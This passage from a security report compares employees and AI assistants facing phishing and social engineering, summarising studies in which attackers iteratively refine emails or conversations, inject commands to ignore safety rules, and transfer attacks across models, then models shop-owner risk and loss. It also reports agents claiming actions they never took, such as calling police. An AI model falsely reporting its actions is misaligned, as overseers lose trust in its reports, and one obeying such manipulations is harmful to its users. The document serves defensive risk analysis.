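Training helped very little. Ho and colleagues compared randomly chosen groups and found that employees who received training after a mistake failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no detectable difference. Similarly, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees and found no significant benefit from either lectures or interactive training. Litvak (2026) cites this result in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*.

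*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) concludes that phishing exploits a lack of attention more than a lack of knowledge, even among the employees who fall for it most. Employees in the experiment rarely read the training material, and whatever benefit the training had came from reminding them that phishing exists. This explanation fits the approval study, in which testers presumably knew that a clearly dangerous command was dangerous.

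### Phishing agents

An agent reads every email to the end, so its failures need a different explanation. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six agents the job of managing an inbox. All six caught every phishing email taken from public collections and complied with none. The researchers then used one model to improve another model's instructions for writing phishing emails, based on how each agent had responded. The agents running on Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 did much worse against the new emails, while the results for those on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. Across 180 tests with the improved emails, the agents failed to catch the phishing in 51 and complied in 21.

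The emails that got through tended to present the request as the next step in work already under way. One praised a colleague's progress on a software migration and then asked for the access token "so I can drop it into the connector settings". Appeals to authority and urgency were more likely to give the attacker away. When Tan and colleagues rewrote their most general set of instructions to use only authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 caught all of the emails, up from 25%. That test used only about a dozen emails for each version, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

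The health system's employees showed a similar pattern. They were suspicious of alarms about their accounts but clicked on dull office notices. People and models may both have learned what a typical scam looks like and be more likely to miss one that resembles ordinary work. The two studies used different emails, so this explanation is tentative, but the shop should include some boring messages in its tests.

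In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a model that holds a conversation instead of sending one email. It poses as a relative, colleague or official to an agent that controls its user's accounts, and it starts with small requests and works up to large ones. In a quarter of the tasks, accomplices confirm the lie when the agent tries to check it. On the Chinese tasks, attackers got money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9% of conversations, from Opus 4.6 in 35.0%, from Gemini 3.1 in 52.5% and from the small model Qwen3-8B in 84.3%. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have checked.

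### Which rates can be compared

It is tempting to set the 30.8% of employees who clicked on the vacation email beside the 16.9% of conversations that GPT-6 lost. But the studies counted different things:

| Study | Who faced the attack | Attack | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Employees | One prepared email a month | Clicking a link | 1.8–30.8%, depending on the email |
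| Litvak | 11 models under ten sets of instructions | One prepared email | Letting a malicious link through | Under 1% to 97% for one model |
| Tan and colleagues | Nine further agents | One email based on what had fooled other agents | Clicking, giving information or drafting an unsafe reply | Above 45% for four of the nine |
| He and colleagues | 11 models | A long conversation | Losing money or sensitive information | 16.9–84.3% on the Chinese tasks |

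An employee who never opened the email counted as a success even though she hadn't judged it, whereas an agent has to deal with every message. Clicking a link is also a smaller mistake than sending money, and an employee who clicks may still become suspicious before she types her password. But the conversations gave the attacker many chances to recover from a refusal, and the health system's emails didn't.

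Litvak puts the usual human failure rate in phishing simulations at about 9% to 20%. That range is a reasonable guide to how often ordinary phishing works on employees, but an 8% failure rate on a different set of emails wouldn't show that an agent resists phishing better than they do.

### A hundred people or a hundred copies

Even a fair comparison of average failure rates leaves out how failures cluster. Suppose 100 shops each employ a clerk who has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of falling for a certain fraudulent email. On average five clerks fall for it, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

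Now suppose the 100 shops replace their clerks with identical copies of one assistant, and there is a 5% chance that every copy falls for the email and a 95% chance that none does. The average number of shops fooled is still five, but the actual number is always 0 or 100.

The spread around the average depends on ρ, the measure of similarity used earlier for repeated test runs. For n workers who each have a chance p of failing,

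variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. Real assistants lie between the extremes, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each shop gives it different instructions. The middle row below supposes that one wording in ten works, and that it works on each copy half the time:

| 100 workers | ρ | Average number who fail | Standard deviation | Chance that none fail | Chance that more than 15 fail |
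|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clerks | 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| Similar assistants | 0.47 | 5 | 15 | 90% | 10% |
| Identical assistants | 1 | 5 | 22 | 95% | 5% |

Clerks' errors aren't fully independent either, since a good lure works on many people. The rates Ho and colleagues report for their ten emails imply a ρ of about 0.07 between two employees who receive the same one. That is enough to produce some days when unusually many employees are fooled, but even the vacation email fooled fewer than a third of its recipients.

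Which arrangement is worse depends on what the attacker needs. If one mistake gives him a way into a company's whole network, 100 independent employees are the worse defence, because he needs only one of them to make a mistake. If each mistake exposes one customer's account, the average loss is the same in all three rows. A single shop's owner faces a 5% chance whichever row she is in. The difference matters to whoever bears the losses of all 100 shops, such as the assistant's supplier, who may see no losses for months and then lose every shop's accounts in a day.

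### When the attacker tries again

Retries mostly put the identical assistants at a disadvantage. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of working on every identical assistant, the attacker has an even chance of finding one that works after about 14 wordings and a 95% chance after 59. He can test only at one shop, then send the other 99 just the email that works.

An attacker who fools one clerk learns much less about whether he can fool the next. He could send 14 differently worded emails to all 100 clerks and expect to fool about 51 of them at least once, but that takes 1,400 emails, and any clerk can report one. Even if each clerk had only a 2% chance of reporting an email, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the first 100 emails was reported.

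The assistant's speed also helps the attacker. Trying 59 wordings would take him two months with a clerk who answers once a day, but an hour with an assistant that answers within a minute. The shop wants the assistant for the same speed, and because it treats the thousandth email of the day as carefully as the first. The owner can keep most of that benefit and still slow the attacker down by having code delay only the answers to refused requests.

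### Whether an attack carries over to another model

If attacks that work on one model usually failed on others, shops could limit their shared risk by using different suppliers. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues developed instructions for writing phishing emails against each of six agents, then tried each set on the other five. The outcome depended more on which agent received the emails than on which agent the instructions had been developed against. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email from all six sets, while the agents on Qwen and Kimi complied with emails developed against several other models.

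Tan and colleagues then combined what had worked into one general set of instructions and tried it on nine agents they had not used to develop it. Four of them caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model he has access to and succeed with it against one he has never seen, at least if the target is weak.

Attacks tuned on one model do not necessarily work best on closely related models. The attacks that Trajectory Labs tuned on Opus 4.7 almost never worked on newer Claude models, even without auto mode, but succeeded in about a fifth of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had no automatic check. The newer Claude models were probably harder to attack in general, which outweighed their similarity to Opus 4.7.

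Models can react to the same change in opposite ways. He and colleagues repeated their conversations with injected commands added, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. The attackers' success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6, perhaps because the crude command made the deception obvious.

A second model from another developer might therefore catch some of what the first one misses. To know how much, the shop needs the share of successful emails that fool both models, but these studies give only a separate rate for each. Until somebody measures the overlap, a strong second model is a safer choice than a weak but different one.

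Different models can also fail together because they follow the same rule, just as people using the same checklist can. Litvak told models to judge an email by whether the sender's web domain matched the domain of its link. On his ordinary test emails, the best version of this instruction caught 93.7% of phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. He then tested phishing emails that satisfied the rule because the attacker had registered a domain and used it for both the sender's address and the link. Models with these instructions lost up to half of their ability to detect phishing. Of the models' written reasons for letting such emails through, 98% were consistent with having followed the rule.

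### Warnings, reports and repairs

Instructions change a model's behaviour far more than training changes an employee's. In Litvak's tests, GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. In tests by He and colleagues, adding a safety instruction cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. The shop's owner can therefore make her assistant more secure in an afternoon, or much less secure by asking for faster replies. She should rerun her tests after every change to the instructions, including the tests with honest customers, because a change can also raise false alarms. Litvak found that adding the same permission to override a rule raised them by 2.6 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

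Deterrence works on employees to some extent, but an assistant has no job to lose. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which emails warning employees about the consequences of another mistake worked as well as training.

An employee who becomes suspicious can warn her colleagues. Agents are less dependable here, because they sometimes claim to have acted when they haven't. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in the 160 Chinese tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. In one example, an agent said it had called the police but had used no tool to do so. A safety instruction reduced attackers' success against another model, GLM-5, from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model's false claims rose from 187 to 221. The owner should rely on the support assistant's statement that it has alerted her only if code sends and logs the alert.

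Weaknesses are easier to repair in an assistant than in a workforce. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the auto mode classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, using both the attacks Anthropic had seen and others it had not. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Every copy of the classifier can receive such a repair at once, whereas the health system's training reached only the employees who clicked, and they completed fewer than 24% of the sessions.

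A bad change spreads just as fast. On the unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An attacker who had kept his failed emails could retry them all after each update.

Because training helps so little, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Such a password manager protects an employee even after she has believed the email, because it won't fill in her password on the thief's site. The confirmation from the old address protects the shop in the same way, whether the thief has fooled the clerk or the assistant.

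## Calculating and accepting the residual risk of a deployment

To choose between the clerk and the assistant, the shop's owner has to turn attack success rates into money. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 fraudsters a month each want a $50 refund they aren't owed, and that each of them stops once the shop has paid him. Then

expected loss = 20 × $50 × P(a fraudster succeeds at least once)

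The retry formula gives the probability for each design:

| Design (invented figures) | Falls for a false claim, per try | Tries allowed | Fraudsters who succeed | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10% | 1 | 10% | $100 |
| Assistant | 2% | 15 | 26.1% | $261 |
| Assistant with a limit | 2% | 3 | 5.9% | $59 |

The assistant is a fifth as likely as the clerk to be fooled on any one try, but it loses more than twice as much when it allows 15 tries. With a 2% chance of being fooled per try, it does better than the clerk only if it allows five tries or fewer.

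The limit also works only if a refused fraudster can't try again elsewhere. Suppose the assistant passes him to the clerk after his third try, and she falls for his story 10% of the time. His overall chance is then 5.9% plus a tenth of the remaining 94.1%, or 15.3%. The expected loss rises to $153, which is more than the clerk loses alone. It would return to $100 if she fell for only 4.4% of these cases, which showing her the three earlier refusals might achieve.

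### Which inputs change the ranking

Since every input is a guess, the owner should change them one at a time and see whether her choice changes too:

| Change (invented figures) | Clerk | Assistant, 15 tries | Assistant, 3 tries | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $261 | $59 | 3 tries |
| 200 fraudsters instead of 20 | $1,000 | $2,614 | $588 | 3 tries |
| Assistant falls for 0.5% per try | $100 | $72 | $15 | 3 tries |
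| Assistant falls for 4% per try | $100 | $458 | $115 | Clerk |
| Clerk falls for 5% | $50 | $261 | $59 | Clerk |
| Clerk allows three tries | $271 | $261 | $59 | 3 tries |
| Assistant attracts twice as many fraudsters | $100 | $523 | $118 | Clerk |
| Fraudsters evade the limit with new accounts | $100 | $261 | $261 | Clerk |

The ranking depends on how often each worker falls for a claim and on whether the limit holds, but not on the number of fraudsters, as long as both desks attract the same fraud. The $261 is the least reliable of the three original figures because it assumes each try is independent. If a few stories always work and the rest never do, the loss could be as low as $20.

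Testing can help determine whether the assistant does better than the clerk. If an attacker gets three tries, the assistant does better if it accepts less than 3.5% of false claims per try. With 15 tries, the rate would need to be below 0.7%. Two successful attacks in 100 test emails are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide a range to decide. Twenty in 1,000 narrow the range to between 1.2% and 3.1%, which is enough to favor the assistant limited to three tries, provided the test emails resemble real fraud.

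The clerk's rate is harder to measure because the owner can't send her 1,000 test emails without disrupting her work. If she falls for 10 out of 100, her true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and she would do better than the limited assistant if it were below 5.9%.

### Costs other than fraud

Fraud is a small part of the cost of running a support desk. Suppose the shop also gets 400 honest claims a month and loses $40 in future business for each honest customer who leaves. The clerk spends five minutes on an ordinary claim, or $2 of her time, and ten minutes on a claim the assistant has already refused three times.

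The clerk wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers, and another 2% give up while they wait for her. The assistant answers at once. With 15 tries, 1% of honest customers don't get their refund, and with three tries, 3% run out before they have explained the problem properly. In the mixed design, the 12 customers who run out of tries go to the clerk, so her rates of 1% and 2% apply only to them.

| Monthly cost (invented figures) | Clerk | Assistant, 15 tries | Assistant, 3 tries, then refusal | Assistant, 3 tries, then clerk |
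|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | $100 | $261 | $59 | $153 |
| Honest customers wrongly refused | $160 | $160 | $480 | $5 |
| Honest customers who give up waiting | $320 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Clerk's time | $840 | $0 | $0 | $123 |
| Model fees | $0 | $70 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $1,420 | $491 | $589 | $341 |

The limited assistant loses the least to fraud, but it costs more than the one with 15 tries because the limit also turns away honest customers. The mixed design costs the least overall, even though it loses more to fraud than the clerk does alone. However, it saves only $150 compared with the assistant with 15 tries, and that saving would disappear if each difficult case took the clerk about 22 minutes instead of ten.

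Nagaraja and Bahsi grade each safeguard from 1 to 4 for the engineering effort, new infrastructure and daily operation it requires, and for the inconvenience it causes users. They don't convert the grades into money, so the grades can't show whether a safeguard is worth having. The grades do help a team remember to consider inconvenience to users, which doesn't appear in an engineering budget.

### When a trick gets out

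The shop could lose far more in a bad month than in an average one. Suppose somebody posts a story online that always gets a refund from the assistant, and 2,000 people use it in a day, so the shop pays out $100,000. The three-try limit doesn't help because the story works on the first try. If code caps automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, the shop loses at most $1,000 that day.

Attackers share methods that work. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, some of the criminals who took over accounts through Meta's recovery tool circulated videos and instructions.

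With the original figures, the three-try assistant saves the shop $41 a month in fraud compared with the clerk. Without the cap, one $100,000 day every 200 years would cancel that saving, while with the cap such a day would have to happen every two years. The clerk is less exposed to this risk because she can't answer 2,000 emails before evening and would probably notice the same story in all of them.

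Once fraudsters have used up the cap, honest customers have to wait for the clerk. The cap also resets every morning, so a trick that nobody notices for a week costs $7,000.

The cap must also cover all copies of the assistant together. If the shop runs ten copies and each has its own $1,000 allowance, the real cap is $10,000. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in agents that delegate work to other agents. Under its rule, the budgets of an agent and its helpers may never add up to more than the agent had left. The software must also reserve each share in a single step, so that two helpers can't claim the same money at once.

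The choice of statistic can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the chance that a trick gets out is 1% a month, and that such a month costs $100,000 in all without the cap and $1,000 with it:

| Fraud loss a month, 3 tries (invented figures) | No daily cap | Cap of $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1,058 | $68 |
| 95th percentile | $150 | $150 |
| Average of the worst 5% of months | About $20,000 | About $350 |

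The 95th percentile is the loss that at least 95 months in 100 don't exceed. It is the same in both columns because the disaster happens in only one month in 100, so an owner who sees only this figure could conclude that the cap is worthless. The last row gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which differs clearly between the columns.

### Account takeover

The shop can cap refunds because it makes the payments itself, so its code can count them. It can't cap the harm from an account takeover in this way, because its code can limit how many addresses change in a day but not how much a thief can do with one account.

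The harm can also vary widely between accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that very short usernames can sell for six figures, and that two of the stolen usernames were together worth over $1 million. Most of the accounts were presumably worth far less to a thief, so an average cost per takeover would be a poor estimate for almost all of them.

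Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. *A bipartisan coalition of 41 attorneys general call on Meta*, published in March 2024 by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, describes thieves who read an account owner's private messages and pose as her to defraud her friends. An account at a mug shop holds less, but it shows where the customer lives. The $400 that the shop owner has assumed for a takeover includes the customer's store credit but no other harm to her.

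If a trick for getting the tool to change email addresses became public and 2,000 people used it, the loss at $400 each would be $800,000. Requiring confirmation from the old address prevents this. Thieves who already control a mailbox can still get through, but their number doesn't jump when somebody posts a new prompt. Confirmation therefore lowers the average loss and removes most of the risk of a very large one.

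### Adding up the routes

Several routes lead to a takeover, and there are two ways to combine them. Van hamme and colleagues score the easiest route, which an attacker will probably try first, but they also recommend looking at the full attack surface, meaning every route that could work. Suppose the annual chances of a takeover are 2% through the clerk, 2% through a stolen mailbox, and 0.5% each through the assistant and an insider. The worst single route has a chance of 2%. If the routes are independent, the chance of a takeover by any of them is

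1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.995) = 4.9%

If better training for the clerk halved her share to 1%, the total would fall to 3.9%, but the worst route would still be at 2%. An owner who tracked only the worst route would think the training had achieved nothing. The total is the right figure for predicting losses, and the worst route is useful for deciding what to fix first.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a score for each path by which a failure can spread through a system:

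risk = F × R × E × S × A ÷ K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how exposed the path is, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the harm spreads along the way. K, which measures the controls, is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

In one example, a bank's agent handles loan documents. A corrupted record misleads the model, the review comes too late, and the error spreads to processes outside the agent. The controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 30% to 22%, which gives a K of 1.34. The risk score is 966,412, and the 95th percentile across simulations is about 2.3 million.

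Karim and colleagues state that the scores are only for comparison and aren't calibrated to actual losses, so they aren't dollar amounts. The example also covers only three quarters of a second, a very short time in the life of a loan application, and its inputs come from expert judgement.

The definition of K is more useful than the scores. A control counts only if it lies on the path being assessed, so a strict refund cap has a K of 1 for account takeover, meaning it does nothing to reduce that risk. Karim and colleagues also warn against multiplying the K values of overlapping controls, such as two email filters that miss the same attacks.

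### Hard limits before risk scores

It can be dangerous to let software use a risk score to decide what an agent may do. Suppose the assistant estimates that an address change is 99.9% likely to be legitimate. If the software allowed changes without confirmation whenever the estimated risk was low enough, a thief would only have to write an email that the assistant rated as low-risk.

Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by checking hard limits first. Their software blocks any action that fails a rule on identity, data, budget or approval, whatever its risk. It then estimates the risk of each action that remains:

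risk = sum over all threats of (likelihood × impact × share that gets past the controls)

It also blocks any action whose risk score is above a ceiling and uses the scores to choose among the rest. A high score can therefore block an action that the rules allow, but a low score can't override the rules. For the shop, the confirmation and the refund cap would be hard limits. The risk score might help the assistant decide whether to refund a broken mug at once, ask for a photograph or pass the claim to the clerk.

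This order limits the damage from a bad estimate, but hard limits depend on correct facts. Tripathi and colleagues express this as

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

A proof about the rules covers only the last term in the risk calculation. If a clerk mistyped a customer's address last year, the code will follow its rules and still send a stranger the request to confirm the change. In the developers' own evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, so it missed about one violation in 20. The agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

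### Where the likelihoods come from

All these methods need estimates of likelihood, and the evidence for those estimates is weak. Van hamme and colleagues rely on expert judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi use ratings of published software flaws, and where no flaw matches an attack on a model, they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw. They cite Bahar and Wazan, who found that such ratings hardly vary between attacks on models.

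Tripathi and colleagues begin with an estimate based on features such as the type of tool and the sensitivity of the data. They then suggest updating it as evidence arrives:

new estimate = (a + successful attacks) ÷ (a + b + attempts)

The constants a and b express the original estimate and how firmly the team holds it. With a = 1 and b = 49, the estimate starts at 2%. If testers then succeed ten times in 200 attempts, it rises to 11 ÷ 250, or 4.4%.

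The formula gives every attempt equal weight. If a supplier runs 10,000 old attacks and all of them fail, the estimate falls to 0.01%, even though a new kind of attack might work every time. A team should therefore count only attacks by people who have studied the current defences.

The owner can't use the shop's own records to correct the estimate for refunds. In the mixed design, about three false claims a month succeed among some 400 honest ones. Even if customers break mugs independently of one another, the number of honest claims will typically vary by about 20 from month to month, so she wouldn't notice three more or fewer. Because she never finds out which mugs were really broken, she can learn the assistant's error rate only by sending it false claims herself.

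Takeovers are easier to count because the victims complain, but they are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of how likely they are. We therefore have the least evidence about the likelihood that matters most. This is a good reason to spend the engineering budget on the confirmation step rather than on estimating that likelihood better.

### Who accepts what remains

Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, which Van hamme and colleagues used as their starting point. The guide doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Under NIST's wider framework for federal systems, a named senior official formally accepts the risk of running each system.

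NIST has also been adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes its plan for "overlays", which tailor the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST announced the plan in August 2025 in response to concerns that included autonomous agents. A company can use an overlay to identify which controls to consider, but it still has to decide whether the remaining loss is tolerable.

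The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223, and David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with them. Under these requirements, a developer that finds a threat it can't resolve should tell the company that operates the system, which must in turn tell its users. This suits prompt injection well because the model's supplier can't remove the weakness, the software company that builds the assistant can limit its consequences, and the shop has to know what risk remains.

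The EU's AI Act also leaves its legal standard to judgement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with measures suited to the circumstances and the risks, but doesn't specify an attack success rate. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable. A tool that screens CVs counts as high-risk, but the support assistant probably doesn't.

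These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These documents leave the decision to the shop's owner, so she should write hers down. For the mixed design, she might accept about $150 a month in false refunds, up to $1,000 on any one day, and no address changes without confirmation. She should also list the events that would make her reconsider, such as a new model from the supplier or a day when refunds reach the cap. Insurance may cover some of the loss, but she should first check that the policy covers payments her own software approved.

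The owner can accept losses to the shop because the money is hers. It is less clear that she can accept the risk of a takeover on a customer's behalf, since the customer gains little from the shop's lower costs. An expected loss that counts only the shop's money will make the assistant look safer than it is, so she should at least include the customer's losses from a takeover.

### When to refuse

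The calculation can lead to David C's conclusion that a language model may be the wrong component. Replacing the clerk-only desk with the mixed design saves the shop $1,079 a month, or about $13,000 a year. Suppose a supplier offers an assistant that can answer more questions because it can search the whole customer database. If it would save as much again, but a theft of the database would cost $5 million, the saving would justify the risk only if the chance of such a theft were below about 0.26% a year.

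The shop couldn't afford a test that would show the chance is that low. The average is also misleading, because a $5 million loss would bankrupt the shop before it could make the money back in good years. If code can't restrict the search to one customer's records, the owner should refuse the feature.

Some practitioners advise against whole categories of use. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide first written for engineers at the company Liberis, warns against browser agents that can use a person's logged-in accounts, because they combine all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The guide quotes Willison's expectation that an agentic browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". It also tells readers not to let a model read their email, though reading email is the support assistant's entire job.

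The guide offers safer ways to use the tool. A browser agent can run in an isolated browser with no logins. A developer who needs information from public forums can have one agent do the research with web access but no private data, check the results, and then give them to a second agent that can see the code. The shop made a similar choice when it let the model read strangers' emails but not search other customers' records.

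Models have improved since the guide appeared in October 2025, and no attack succeeded in Anthropic's later browser test with the safeguards on. This weakens the objection to browser agents that attacks usually work. It doesn't resolve Willison's objection that nobody can rule out an attack, and a logged-in browser may give the agent access to a bank account. A user who can do the same job without logging in loses little by following the guide's advice.

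The other argument against refusing a deployment is that the alternative may also be bad. Two years before attackers exploited Meta's AI recovery tool, the attorneys general wrote to the company about a dramatic rise in account takeovers over the previous year and about users who had turned to them because they couldn't get help from Meta. Keeping the old process would have left those users without help. But Meta could have made the process faster and kept the check on the new address, so the tool's failure is an argument against that design, not against all automated recovery.

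The owner can also refuse to automate some tasks without rejecting the whole tool. She can let the assistant pay for broken mugs, have it answer requests for a new address with a link to the settings page, and leave customers who have lost access to their mailbox to the clerk. Waiting to automate that last task does little harm, because few customers need it. If a supplier later offers a way to verify those customers in code, she can reconsider.
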